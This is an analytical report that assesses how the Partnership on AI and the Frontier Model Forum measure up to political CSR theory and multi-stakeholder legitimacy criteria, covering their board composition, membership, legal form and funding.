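# The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum judged by the standards of political corporate social responsibility

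## The two bodies and the theory used to judge them

The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum are US non-profits that AI companies founded to work out how to develop and use artificial intelligence responsibly. Five technology companies announced the Partnership in September 2016, and four AI developers announced the Forum in July 2023. Both work on problems that extend well beyond the companies themselves, such as how to handle AI-made media and the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

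Political corporate social responsibility, or political CSR, is the theory that companies must justify their rules through public deliberation when they take on rule-making that states usually do. Public deliberation means an exchange of reasons in which participants may change their positions because of a better argument. Guido Palazzo and Andreas Scherer, two management scholars in Switzerland, set out the theory in papers published between 2006 and 2011. Their examples were sweatshops and forests, so this report also examines how well the theory applies to AI.

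### Why a company's rules need justifying

Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, start from an older division of labour in which governments make the rules and look after the public good, while companies earn profits within those rules. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this view in 1970, when he argued that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit while following society's basic rules, both in law and in ethical custom. On this view, a company owes the public no further explanation because it is a private actor and customers who dislike it can go elsewhere. The state does owe the public an explanation, because it can coerce people.

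"Keep to society's rules" presupposes one society with one set of rules, but a multinational works under many legal systems and moral codes, some of which contradict each other. International law does not fill the gap. Scherer, Rasche and colleagues (2016) point out in *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* that none of it legally binds private actors who operate globally. Meanwhile, companies have taken up work that used to belong to governments. Scherer's lecture slides *Towards a Political Conception of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2011) list public health, education, the protection of human rights in repressive countries, and self-regulation where the law is missing. A clothing company that writes a labour code for its suppliers, for example, makes a rule for thousands of workers who have no vote on it.

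In *Toward a political conception of corporate responsibility* (2007), Scherer and Palazzo treat the firm as a political actor. Their 2011 paper described political CSR as a model of governance with "business firms contributing to global regulation and providing public goods". A public good, such as peace, is one that a person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can be prevented from enjoying. Scherer and colleagues later decided that this definition of political CSR put too much emphasis on the word "global". Their revised definition covers any case, including local ones, in which public authorities are "unable or unwilling" to provide the public good.

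That amendment matters a good deal for AI because most of the companies behind the two bodies are American, and the United States has the means to regulate them. Any gap in the rules is therefore better explained by the government being unwilling to act, or not having acted yet, than by its being unable to. The companies might have an interest in keeping such a gap open.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

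An organisation has legitimacy when people generally regard what it does as proper by the norms of their society. Palazzo and Scherer take this definition from the sociologist Mark Suchman, along with his division of legitimacy into three kinds.

A company has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it serves their own interests. It has cognitive legitimacy when people accept it out of habit, as a natural part of how things work, and hardly think about it. It has moral legitimacy when people consciously judge that its conduct is right, which they do by giving and weighing reasons in public.

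Palazzo and Scherer argue that companies can no longer rely on pragmatic and cognitive legitimacy as much as they do. Pragmatic legitimacy exists only among the groups who benefit, and it does not last. An AI company with many contented users has plenty of it, but their contentment gives a job applicant rejected by a screening program no reason to accept the result. Cognitive legitimacy lasts only until somebody questions what a company does. Palazzo and Scherer give the example of American companies that moved offshore to reduce their taxes. The practice drew little notice until after September 11, 2001, when people began to call it unpatriotic. This change came from public attention rather than from the law.

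That leaves moral legitimacy, which a company cannot buy or produce through public relations, and trying to do so can backfire. Palazzo and Scherer cite earlier work on companies that adopt visible, well-regarded practices "while leaving the essential machinery of the organization intact". Any industry ethics body faces the suspicion that it is such a practice. A launch announcement cannot confirm or dispel that suspicion, because sincere and cynical founders would publish much the same text.

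The philosophical foundation is the work of Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid if the people it affects could accept it in an open argument decided by reasons and not by the speakers' power. Taken literally, this would require every affected person to take part in an unlimited discussion, which Scherer calls utopian because a company also has to make a profit and stay competitive. He and Palazzo therefore rely on Habermas's later writing about democracy, where the test is whether institutional arrangements exist through which public argument can reach and change decisions. They contrast deliberation, in which participants are prepared to change their minds, with bargaining, in which each side uses threats and incentives to get as much as it can of what it already wanted.

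Scherer's worked example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Governments at a 1992 United Nations conference failed to agree on shared standards for protecting forests, and the next year a group of companies and non-governmental organisations founded the Council to set them instead. Its highest body, the General Assembly, balances members' voting power across environmental, social and economic chambers, and independent bodies do the certifying. Scherer distinguishes creating a new institution with critics, as these companies did, from inviting critics into a company's own decision-making, and this distinction applies directly to AI.

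### Where the theory is open to attack

Robert Reich, whom Palazzo and Scherer cite as an opponent, argued in 1998 that companies that meddle in the state's affairs probably weaken the political system. Palazzo and Scherer reply that companies have already become political, so the remaining question is whether they must answer for it in public. This reply is strong where no state can act, but weaker for a technology whose leading developers are within reach of capable legislatures, because those legislatures could make the rules instead.

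Palazzo and Scherer also concede some difficulties that are serious for a theory so reliant on talk. Activists often refuse to join discussions with companies because they expect the company's power to decide the outcome. Pressure rather than deliberation first put sweatshop conditions on the public agenda. When a conflict concerns deeply held values, one side may regard any compromise as a betrayal, and talking may then only make matters worse. A campaigning group's refusal to hold talks with AI companies therefore does not by itself show that the companies acted in bad faith or that the group was unreasonable.

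### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google with its London laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society on 28 September 2016. In their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the founders said the Partnership would advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices in areas including fairness, transparency, privacy and reliability. They also said that it would publish its research under an open licence and that it did not intend to lobby governments.

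The release was fairly specific about the role of outsiders. It promised "equal representation of corporate and non-corporate members" on the board, and leadership shared with "academics, user group advocates and industry domain experts". Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind (2016) went further in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, writing of "new models of open collaboration and accountability". But the two non-corporate organisations that the release named as being in talks were the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Both consist of people who build or study AI, so neither is a civil-society organisation in the sense used here, which is a non-profit group independent of business and government that speaks for a cause or for affected people.

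The journalist Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that the founders aimed at least partly to defuse public fears about AI. Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, partly confirmed this by telling the press that the venture would "improve customer trust and benefit society". Customer trust is pragmatic legitimacy, but seeking it does not condemn the project, since a company can enter a discussion for selfish reasons and still be bound by the outcome.

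The Partnership's own publications give different accounts of who founded it. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* attributes the founding to a coalition of technology companies, civil-society organisations and academic institutions. An earlier version of the Partnership on AI's *About Us* page says that researchers from six companies (Apple is the sixth) led the formal establishment in late 2016, and that six non-profit directors joined the board in 2017, which "expanded the Partnership into a multi-stakeholder organization". A multi-stakeholder initiative is a private body in which companies and non-business groups jointly set or oversee standards of conduct. The earlier account fits the press coverage of the time much better. It also makes the Partnership somewhat unlike the Forest Stewardship Council, because companies designed the organisation and then invited others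 in, although they did so early and promised equal numbers.

The same earlier page contains the promise that comes closest to political CSR. One of the Partnership's four goals was to provide an open platform for discussion and to make sure that key stakeholders had "the knowledge, resources, and overall capacity to participate fully". A discussion among equals requires this kind of support, because a small charity without the time and expertise cannot argue on equal terms with Google's research staff. The current mission statement refers to "Bringing diverse voices together across global sectors, disciplines, and demographics" so that AI developments benefit people and society. The current *About Us* page describes the organisation as "not a trade group or advocacy organization".

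### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and two of the four had also founded the Partnership. *Frontier Model Forum*, their joint announcement on Google's blog, called it "a new industry body". It would focus on frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and admit only organisations that develop and deploy them. Its objectives were to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer.

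The Frontier Model Forum has since narrowed its purpose and now lists three mandates: best practices and support for standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. It no longer lists climate and cancer. Its work concentrates on large risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and advanced cyberattacks.

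When the founders launched the Frontier Model Forum, they committed in a single sentence to seek, within weeks, the views of civil society and governments "on the design of the Forum" and on how to work together. They also promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives, but the founding companies would establish the charter, governance and funding. An early page of the Forum's website carried almost the same sentence about consultation, with "the work of the Forum" in place of its design. This may only be a copy-editor's change. In political CSR, however, the difference matters, because people consulted on the design can still influence who will decide things later, while people consulted on the work are commenting on a body whose shape others have already fixed.

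Political CSR judges a body by what it does, whatever it calls itself, so its standards apply to the Forum even if, as a defender could object, the Forum never claimed to be a multi-stakeholder initiative. The launch announcement described the Partnership on AI as a valuable effort of that sort, which the Forum would look for ways to support. Engineers from four companies who compare notes on testing methods owe the public little explanation. But the Forum's founders offered best practices and standards for the safe development of a technology on which, they said, governments too wanted "appropriate guardrails". The public's claim to a say in those practices grows stronger the more they take the place of public rules.

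### What the legal forms imply

The Partnership is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and the Forum is a business association under section 501(c)(6). Both are non-profits, so neither may pass its earnings to private shareholders, but they are legally meant to serve different groups.

A 501(c)(3) organisation must operate exclusively for charitable or similar purposes. The IRS, the US tax authority, says it must not exist "for the benefit of private interests". Donations to it are tax-deductible. It may do some lobbying, but it can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its activities.

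Section 501(c)(6) of the tax code covers business leagues, a category that includes chambers of commerce, trade associations and professional football leagues. The IRS defines a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest, whose purpose is to promote that interest. Its activities must aim to improve business conditions for a whole line of business. It may lobby on matters relevant to its purpose without risking its tax exemption.

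The Forum says that it does not lobby and that it provides public benefits. Its legal form is compatible with both claims. Its promise not to lobby gives up more than the Partnership's equivalent promise did, because the Partnership chose a legal form that restricts lobbying anyway. A business league for safety is also a coherent idea. Every developer would suffer if one developer's model contributed to a disaster, so they share a business interest in preventing one. The difficulty arises when the industry's interest differs from the public's, for instance over how much delay or expense a safety measure is worth. In those cases, the Partnership's legal purpose is to serve the public, while the Forum's is to serve its line of business.

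Tax law defines for whose benefit each organisation exists, but neither section requires an organisation to let the people its work affects take part in its decisions. A trade association can invite public comment on its drafts, while a charity can be run from the top down by friends of its donors. Whether either body gives outsiders a real part in its decisions depends on its membership, board and funding.

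## The tests and how to apply them

*Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Mena and Palazzo, 2012) turns the theory into seven criteria that an outsider can check. It starts from a distinction the political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew for governments. Input legitimacy comes from how a body makes its rules: who takes part, on what terms and how openly. Output legitimacy comes from what the rules achieve: how many firms they cover, whether they fit the problem and whether anyone enforces them. Governments get much of their input legitimacy from elections, but private bodies have no electorate, so Mena and Palazzo looked for design features that could serve the same purpose.

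They attach a question and some suggested measurements to each criterion but set no pass marks. The grades in the table below are an addition to their scheme.

### How a body makes its rules

Inclusion means that the people an issue affects take part in the body's structures and processes. Mena and Palazzo follow the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who counts people as affected when a decision significantly limits or changes what they can do. The evidence is a list of who sits on the highest decision-making body and any public complaints from groups left out. The usual mistake is to count the logos on a membership page. The EU Water Initiative, which tried to bring water to sub-Saharan Africa, involved European organisations but too few African ones, and a long list of European names would not have fixed that. For a guideline on AI in hiring, an assessor would look for people who speak for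 job applicants.

Procedural fairness is a separate criterion from inclusion because a body can include people and still ignore them. It concerns whether the decision-making structure neutralises differences in power. An assessor needs to know the voting rules, any veto rights and the weight of each group's votes. The Kimberley Process, which deals with the diamond trade, consults companies and civil-society organisations, but governments alone decide. People often mistake that sort of consultation for a share in the decision. The Forest Stewardship Council gives its chambers equal votes, but Mena and Palazzo cite research showing that this formal equality does not always carry over into decisions. An assessor can check for this by finding one contested decision and seeing who got their way.

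Consensual orientation is Mena and Palazzo's term for a culture of cooperation and reasonable disagreement. It does not require unanimity, which they consider unlikely among groups with conflicting aims. They suggest reading the minutes and counting how often participants changed position after hearing someone else's argument, or cooperated in other ways, such as by disclosing confidential information. A unanimous statement is poor evidence of this culture, because companies with the same interest can agree without persuading each other.

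Transparency covers both how the body makes decisions and how well its members perform. The relevant documents are its procedure for making rules, its voting records and its monitoring results. The number of publications is not a good measure of transparency, because a body can publish many reports on its subject without disclosing who approved them.

### What the rules achieve

Coverage is the number of companies that follow a rule, preferably expressed as a share of the companies whose conduct matters or of their output. It differs from the number of members, because joining the body may not commit an organisation to anything specific. A small membership can also give good coverage if a few firms make up most of an industry.

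Efficacy is how well the rules fit the problem. Mena and Palazzo suggest comparing what a rule demands with what independent experts recommend, then checking whether the problem has shrunk and what side effects the rule has had. A busy programme of work is weak evidence of efficacy, because private rules often deal with the changes that burden companies least. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (2012) makes this argument about labour standards and explores it by coding 805 factory audits from the Fair Labor Association. It argues that programmes under company influence put more effort into detecting violations on wages, hours and safety than into defending the right to form unions and strike, because fixing those violations protects a brand, while strong unions reduce managers' control.

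Enforcement depends on who checks and on what happens after a breach. Mena and Palazzo distinguish four kinds of monitoring:

- Self-monitoring, in which a company checks its own compliance.
- First-party monitoring by the initiative or one of its participants.
- Second-party monitoring by an audit firm that somebody pays for the job.
- Third-party monitoring by an independent civil-society or governmental organisation.

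They expect the last of these to produce the most compliance. An assessor should ask for the sanctions policy and for cases in which the body used it. A company's published promise to report on itself is self-monitoring, though people often treat it as enforcement. The promise is binding only if someone else checks it and a breach has a consequence.

| Criterion | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
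| Inclusion | People the issue affects, or representatives they chose, sit on the top decision-making body | Civil-society organisations sit there, but the people most affected had no part in choosing them | Only companies and technical experts sit there |
| Procedural fairness | Outsiders hold at least as many votes as companies, including on the rules themselves | Outsiders vote, but companies can outvote them or take key decisions elsewhere | The body at most consults outsiders, and companies decide |
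| Consensual orientation | Records show participants changing position because of arguments | The body answers objections with reasons, but no position moves | Participants trade fixed demands, or objections get no reply |
| Transparency | The body publishes how it makes rules and how each member performs | It publishes one of these, or summaries only | It publishes neither |
| Coverage | Most companies able to cause the harm follow the rule | Leading companies follow it, but important ones do not | Few or no companies have accepted a specific rule |
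| Efficacy | The rule demands what independent experts recommend, and the problem shrinks | The rule addresses the problem but demands less, or nobody has measured its effect | The rule demands only what companies already do, or misses the problem |
| Enforcement | An independent party checks, and breaches have consequences | Outside checks or consequences exist, but not both | Companies check themselves, and a breach costs nothing |

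Some of this evidence is private; few bodies publish their minutes, for example. Where the record is missing, the fair grade is "not shown" rather than "failed", because nobody has observed the conduct. The gap still counts against the body on transparency.

### Telling deliberation from coordination

The criterion of consensual orientation needs a fuller test because both deliberation and coordination can produce an agreed text. Coordination aligns the conduct or public positions of firms that already share an interest.

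This contrast rests on Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action. In communicative action, people try to reach a shared understanding, and each is prepared to drop a claim that turns out to be indefensible. In strategic action, each person has a fixed goal and tries to influence the others in whatever way serves it, including by offering arguments that happen to be useful. Two firms haggling over a price act strategically, and so do two firms that agree at once on a joint position because it suits them both. Acting strategically is not improper. If five laboratories settle on one format for reporting security flaws, for example, everybody is probably better off.

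Mena and Palazzo say it is neither realistic nor desirable for companies to forget their interests. They contrast a "public-spirited culture of cooperation" with a forum for bargaining between irreconcilable interests. The difference is partly one of attitude, which an assessor cannot see, but the assessor can use four questions to look for traces that deliberation would leave.

*Who sets the agenda?* A body can openly discuss every item on its agenda and still leave out the most important one. Evidence that outsiders help set the agenda would be a topic they added that the companies would rather avoid. For example, the companies might want to discuss how to label a certain kind of product, while outsiders get the body to discuss whether to release it at all.

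*Does the body record disagreement?* Dissenting statements and split votes are good signs. If a body includes both companies and their critics but its documents contain no dissent, someone has probably edited it out, or the critics have stopped objecting.

*Does it answer objections?* A body that asks for comments should also publish them and explain why it accepted or rejected the main ones, as US federal agencies generally have to do when they make rules. Comparing the draft with the final text shows whether the consultation changed anything of substance.

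*Has any firm changed its position?* A change of position is the best evidence but the hardest to interpret, since companies change position for many reasons. An assessor should establish what the firm held before, when it heard the objection, when it changed position, and whether a new law, lawsuit or boycott intervened. A change is strong evidence if it cost the firm money and the firm attributed it to the objection. Even then, the firm may have acted strategically, so the test can establish only a probability.

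One such change shows that a body has deliberated at least once. If a body answers objections in public but no firm has made such a change, the body may have deliberated, but this is unproven. If companies also control the agenda and outsiders cannot see what anyone objected to, "coordination" describes the body's work better until new evidence turns up.

### How older bodies score

Nobody should judge the AI bodies against an ideal that no organisation has met. Two older initiatives make useful comparisons.

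The Fair Labor Association grew out of a 1996 White House meeting where President Clinton challenged clothing and footwear companies and non-governmental organisations to improve factory conditions together. It began in 1999 and became fully operational three years later. The Global Network Initiative, launched in 2008 after two years of negotiation, covers how technology companies protect free expression and privacy when governments make demands on them.

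Baumann-Pauly, Nolan and colleagues (2017), in *Industry-Specific Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives That Govern Corporate Human Rights Standards*, assessed the input and output legitimacy of both initiatives. They concluded that initiatives that govern corporate conduct in a single industry "have great potential to develop legitimacy". In her summary of the working paper, *Addressing Corporate Human Rights Challenges through Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, Baumann-Pauly called the initial findings encouraging and said that private collaborations can "in principle" close governance gaps. The remaining challenges she listed included securing active participation by non-governmental organisations and finding suitable ways to measure impact.

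These conclusions call for some caution. Members of the team prepared the case studies, and *Filling the governance gap*, a 2016 post from the centre where Baumann-Pauly was research director, lists three of the study's authors among staff who had been involved in such initiatives as board members, participants or employees. They knew these organisations well but also had reasons to favour them. The conclusions are also modest, using "potential" and "in principle" to describe organisations that had by then existed for years.

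The Fair Labor Association does well on the criterion of procedural fairness. Its board has equal numbers of company, university and non-governmental representatives, and can put a company's membership under special review or end it. The association only partly meets the criterion of inclusion. The board has seats for labour representatives, but in 2016 no factory worker sat on it, and neither did any national union or workers' rights organisation from the main producing countries. John Ruggie, the United Nations' special representative on business and human rights, had called the association the "gold standard" among such initiatives.

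The Global Network Initiative is the closer comparison, because Google, Microsoft and Facebook all joined it, and Google and Microsoft also helped found both AI bodies. According to the Global Network Initiative (2024), its board has equal numbers of company and non-company representatives. In 2016 the six member companies held eight seats, half the board, while non-governmental organisations, investors and academics divided the other half, so the companies had more seats than any other single group.

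Independent assessors examine each company every two to three years to judge whether it is making "a good faith effort" to apply the principles "with improvement over time", according to the initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025). The initiative's *Assessment FAQ* adds that the company may correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the report goes to the board, which makes the final decision. The reports stay confidential. All three companies in the first round complied, as the digital-rights group Access Now noted in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. All five complied in the round that the Global Network Initiative (2016) published, and the board reached a similar finding in *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. The public summaries do not show whether these companies behave well or the standard is easy to meet. The arrangement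 earns a pass for procedural fairness and a partial grade for transparency. It also shows that some of the companies behind the AI bodies will let outsiders inspect sensitive decisions.

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is much more pessimistic. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, based the report on a decade of work on 40 international standard-setting initiatives, including both of these. Its researchers interviewed hundreds of participants, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, and observed meetings. They concluded that the initiatives are not effective tools for holding companies to account or protecting people's rights.

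Their figures give a rough idea of what is normal:

- Among initiatives that disclosed who sits on their main decision-making body, 98 per cent included both industry and civil society, but only 13 per cent included affected people. None gave affected people a majority.
- Of the initiatives that monitored compliance, half published the monitoring reports.
- Of the 18 with the power to discipline members, 11 listed those they had suspended or expelled.
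- Almost a third had no grievance mechanism.
- Only 5 of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect within the previous five years.

MSI Integrity also found that decision-making rules can hinder reform. Civil-society organisations usually need company votes to strengthen a standard, and long procedures exhaust the side with less money. This complicates Mena and Palazzo's preference for consensus. If everyone must agree, anyone content with the status quo can in effect veto change, so an assessor should look at how positions moved rather than how many people signed.

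In its *Statement on the Not Fit for Purpose Report*, the Fair Labor Association objected that it had never tried to replace government and had campaigned for stronger labour laws. Baumann-Pauly and Glimcher (2021), in *Seeking a ‘Smart Mix’*, called MSI Integrity's conclusion an overgeneralisation that lumps effective initiatives together with ineffective ones. They proposed five conditions for identifying the effective ones: governance by all stakeholder groups, standards that match international law and technical expertise, independent monitoring, real penalties and public transparency. These conditions are sensible and overlap heavily with Mena and Palazzo's. However, the argument is a little circular, because Baumann-Pauly and Glimcher modelled the conditions partly on the Fair Labor Association and then offered that association as proof that an initiative can meet them.

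MSI Integrity's study is also limited, because much of it documents missing safeguards and missing evidence of impact, and it does not compare industries that have an initiative with similar industries that lack one. It therefore gives more support to the claim that nobody has shown these bodies protect people than to the claim that they make no difference. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both want public regulation alongside private initiatives, and MSI Integrity accepts that the initiatives are useful for learning, experimenting and building trust.

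These results set a fairly low ordinary standard for the AI bodies on enforcement and a higher one on board membership. Civil-society directors are normal in this field and earn no special credit, while a board made up entirely of companies would be unusual. An AI body that published each member's compliance would be ahead of many older bodies.

### Whether the tests fairly apply to the Forum

A defender of the Frontier Model Forum could argue that these tests don't apply to it. Mena and Palazzo define a multi-stakeholder initiative as cooperation between at least two of three groups (governments, companies and civil society), and the Forum admits only companies. Their definition also excludes bodies that only let organisations learn from one another, because the question of democratic legitimacy arises only when a body issues rules. On this account, the Forum cannot fail at representing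 the public, because it is a technical trade body that never set out to do so.

The argument from definition is weak, because Mena and Palazzo's own list includes Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, where outsiders have at most a consultative role. They also grade the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American Forest & Paper Association founded. The initiative at first relied on companies to monitor themselves, but it changed its procedures after heavy criticism from environmental groups. About ten years later it nearly matched the Forest Stewardship Council for consensual orientation and transparency. Its history suggests that it is fair to apply these tests to a trade body, and that such a body can improve when judged by them.

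The defender is partly right about what the Forum does. Private discussion of a newly found security flaw counts as learning. But Mena and Palazzo count even voluntary recommendations and guidelines on how companies should behave as rule-making, and the Forum's best practices fit that description.

The case for applying the tests is strongest where such guidance concerns risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. For example, the leading developers might agree that strict safeguards are necessary only once a model would give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Scientists can estimate how much help a model gives, but they cannot determine by experiment how much is tolerable, because that depends on how one weighs the benefits of release against the chance of deaths among people who never used the product and cannot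 opt out of the risk. Governments normally make this sort of judgement for drugs and dams, and whoever makes it for everyone exercises public power. Baumann-Pauly and Glimcher make a similar argument about human rights rules, writing that an organisation whose governing body does not include all stakeholder groups "is unable to claim legitimate decision-making".

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "for everyone". Each developer already imposes some risk on strangers when it picks a threshold for its own models. The Forum adds to that power only if its members adopt a common threshold, or if regulators and courts start to treat its guidance as the measure of reasonable care. If the Forum only describes what its members do separately, the power stays with the companies, and they are the ones who owe the explanation. Its outputs have to be examined to determine whether its guidance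 has this wider effect. Defenders of the Forum can excuse leaving the public out by arguing that the guidance has little effect on anyone's conduct, but that argument weakens the claim that the Forum makes AI safer.

A more practical objection is that an AI body cannot be fully transparent, because publishing exactly how a model could help with a weapon would be reckless. It can still publish who approved a recommendation, what procedure they followed and which objections they overruled. The Global Network Initiative lets a mixed board read confidential reports that the public cannot see, and a body concerned with weapons could let a few cleared outsiders do the same.

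A narrow expert group may also write better rules. Mena and Palazzo concede that a wider range of participants makes agreement harder and may weaken the result. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues likewise argue in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives* that the two kinds of legitimacy can conflict. In the early negotiations over the Fair Labor Association's code, unions and some non-governmental organisations left because the parties could not agree on living wages and on freedom of association in China. These drawbacks of inclusion are easier to justify for some decisions than for others.

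### How much each test counts

Mena and Palazzo find it hard to rank their criteria and expect the weights to vary with the industry and the issue. For AI, it makes sense to vary them with the activity. When companies warn each other about a security flaw, efficacy matters most and a public vote is unnecessary. When a body recommends a method for testing models, the method should score well on efficacy and coverage, and the body should publish enough for independent scientists to check it. When a body recommends how much risk is acceptable, all seven criteria and the deliberation test apply in full. Inclusion and procedural fairness then become requirements that high scores on other criteria cannot offset, because the people who bear the risk have no other way to influence the decision.

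The Partnership on AI calls itself a multi-stakeholder organisation, so the input tests apply to it in full. The output tests matter at least as much. If its recommendations leave companies free to do as they like, the Partnership may still be a good place for learning, but membership would be weak evidence of how a company behaves. Mena and Palazzo hold that neither inputs nor outputs alone can make a body democratically legitimate. Each body should therefore receive separate input and output grades, because averaging them would let a well-balanced board offset rules that nobody has to follow.

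## Who belongs, who governs and who pays

The Partnership on AI has many more members than the Frontier Model Forum, a larger budget, and board seats for people from outside industry. These differences count toward inclusion and procedural fairness only if they give outsiders a say in decisions.

### The Partnership's 141 partners

The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* names 141 partners. The table below sorts them by main activity. The civil-society row includes non-profits that mainly serve or speak for a cause or a group of people. Non-profits that mainly do research are in a separate row.

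| Type of partner | Number | Share | Based in the US | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-society organisations | 35 | 25% | 26 | ACLU, WITNESS, Data Privacy Brazil |
| Universities and their centres | 26 | 18% | 14 | MIT Media Lab, Oxford Internet Institute |
| Companies | 25 | 18% | 18 | Apple, Mastercard, Sony |
| Research institutes and think tanks | 24 | 17% | 11 | Chatham House, Data & Society |
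| Professional and business associations | 11 | 8% | 9 | Association for Computing Machinery, Business for Social Responsibility |
| Funders | 9 | 6% | 9 | Ford Foundation, Google.org |
| Media organisations | 7 | 5% | 3 | BBC, Associated Press |
| Public bodies | 4 | 3% | 0 | UNICEF, Korea AI Safety Institute |
| Total | 141 | 100% | 90 | |

Some of these placements are debatable. Moving the five associations that mainly serve businesses into the company row would raise it to 30, and counting every think tank and research institute as civil society would raise that row to 59. Google also appears three times, as Google, Google.org and DeepMind. But under any reasonable sorting, companies make up less than a third of the total.

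The regional balance is much worse. About 64 per cent of the partners have their headquarters in the United States, and adding Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe brings the share to 87 per cent. Asia has ten partners, Africa three and Latin America one. (Three United Nations agencies count as international here, although they are based in New York.) As with the EU Water Initiative, having many partners does not make up for having so few from Africa.

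Part of the recent growth may also reflect a change in record-keeping. The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* counted 128 partners in 16 countries, and the Partnership reported 13 new ones in 2025. Yet 23 names on the 2025 list were missing from the list printed a year earlier, and eight of them are grant-makers, such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The Partnership had probably counted some of its philanthropic backers as partners before it began printing their names. Five more organisations joined in April 2026, according to the Partnership, including the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, a consortium that builds tests for AI systems.

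Anthropic is the most notable absence from the Partnership, because the other five members of the Forum are all partners. The developers xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are not on the partner list either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is listed as a director of the Partnership in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, in the tax records on *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page run by the US news organisation ProPublica.

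The list contains no trade union, which is a more serious gap under the test of inclusion. The Partnership publishes guidance on how AI companies should treat the people who label and check their training data. Its partners include Sama, Invisible Technologies and Prolific, which supply or recruit people for such work, but no organisation run by those workers. The closest is United for Respect, which organises retail workers in the United States.

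### The Partnership's board

The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from other organisations. According to the Partnership on AI, the non-company half can include people from public bodies and universities as well as non-profits. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which rotates between them each year.

Before some changes in August 2025, the Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page listed 18 directors, split equally between companies and other organisations, as the Partnership had promised. Nine came from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, the Ford Foundation, the AI Collaborative, the Brookings Institution, a disarmament centre in Vienna, the University of Washington, the University of Pretoria and Brown University.

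Of those nine non-company organisations, only the ACLU is plainly a civil-society organisation, and it accounts for one of the 18 directors. The other non-company directors were mostly academics, policy researchers and people from philanthropy. They may well be independent-minded, but job applicants and data workers had no part in choosing them. One director worked at an African institution, and none worked at an institution in Asia or Latin America.

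In August 2025 the Partnership on AI announced three replacements on its board. Christina Colclough, who campaigns for workers to have a voice in how employers use technology, replaced the law lecturer William Covington, which brought the board closer to the people its labour guidance concerns. One DeepMind executive replaced another, and a new director from IBM replaced Francesca Rossi, also of IBM. This suggests that some of the company seats belong in practice to particular companies. Rossi was a researcher, whereas her successor runs IBM's technology policy.

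The founding companies have kept much of their position on the board. The Partnership amended its bylaws to let companies other than the founders hold seats, but the founders (counting Apple) still held six of the nine company seats on the 18-member board. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired the board until at least 2023, followed by Jerremy Holland of Apple. In 2026 Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, became the first chair from outside the founding companies. The Partnership named a Capital One executive and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, as his vice-chairs.

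### What partners can vote on

Partners appear to have no vote on how the Partnership is run. US non-profits must state in their annual tax return whether members can elect directors and whether anyone outside the board must approve its governance decisions, and must explain any "yes". The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, contains no explanation, so the answer to both questions was almost certainly no. A nominations committee of the board also helps to find new directors, so the directors seem to choose their own successors. The board must approve every application to become a partner.

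Directors have less control over what the Partnership recommends. The Partnership says they approve the overall research and strategic framework but "do not make determinations about the substance or outcomes" of individual projects. This is a sensible precaution, meant to stop companies on the board from blocking a recommendation that would cost them money, but it also means that the ACLU's director has no vote on that recommendation. Partners contribute to the work collectively, and the Partnership then makes what it calls "independent determinations". Its staff, who numbered 28 in 2024, presumably make the final decision, under a chief executive who answers to the board.

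The Global Network Initiative's evenly divided board votes on whether each company has kept its commitments. The Partnership's board is also evenly divided, but it decides strategy and appointments, while the wording of guidelines is worked out elsewhere, without a published voting rule.

Committees may have some influence on that wording. In 2025 the Partnership set up a European steering committee and the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers who advise on the independence and rigour of its work. It also has a steering committee on the use of AI in large organisations. An assessor would want to know who picks the members of these bodies and whether staff have ever overruled them.

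On the scale set out earlier, the Partnership earns partial grades for both inclusion and procedural fairness. Civil society is represented on its board, but the people most affected did not choose those representatives. Outsiders hold half the board's votes, but those votes do not cover the Partnership's recommendations.

### Who pays for the Partnership

The Partnership on AI reports that companies supplied 53 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47 per cent, but it did not give a total in dollars. In 2024 the split was 80 per cent corporate, 14 per cent philanthropic and 6 per cent other. Its tax return lists total revenue of $9.0 million for 2024, so companies must have given roughly $7.2 million that year.

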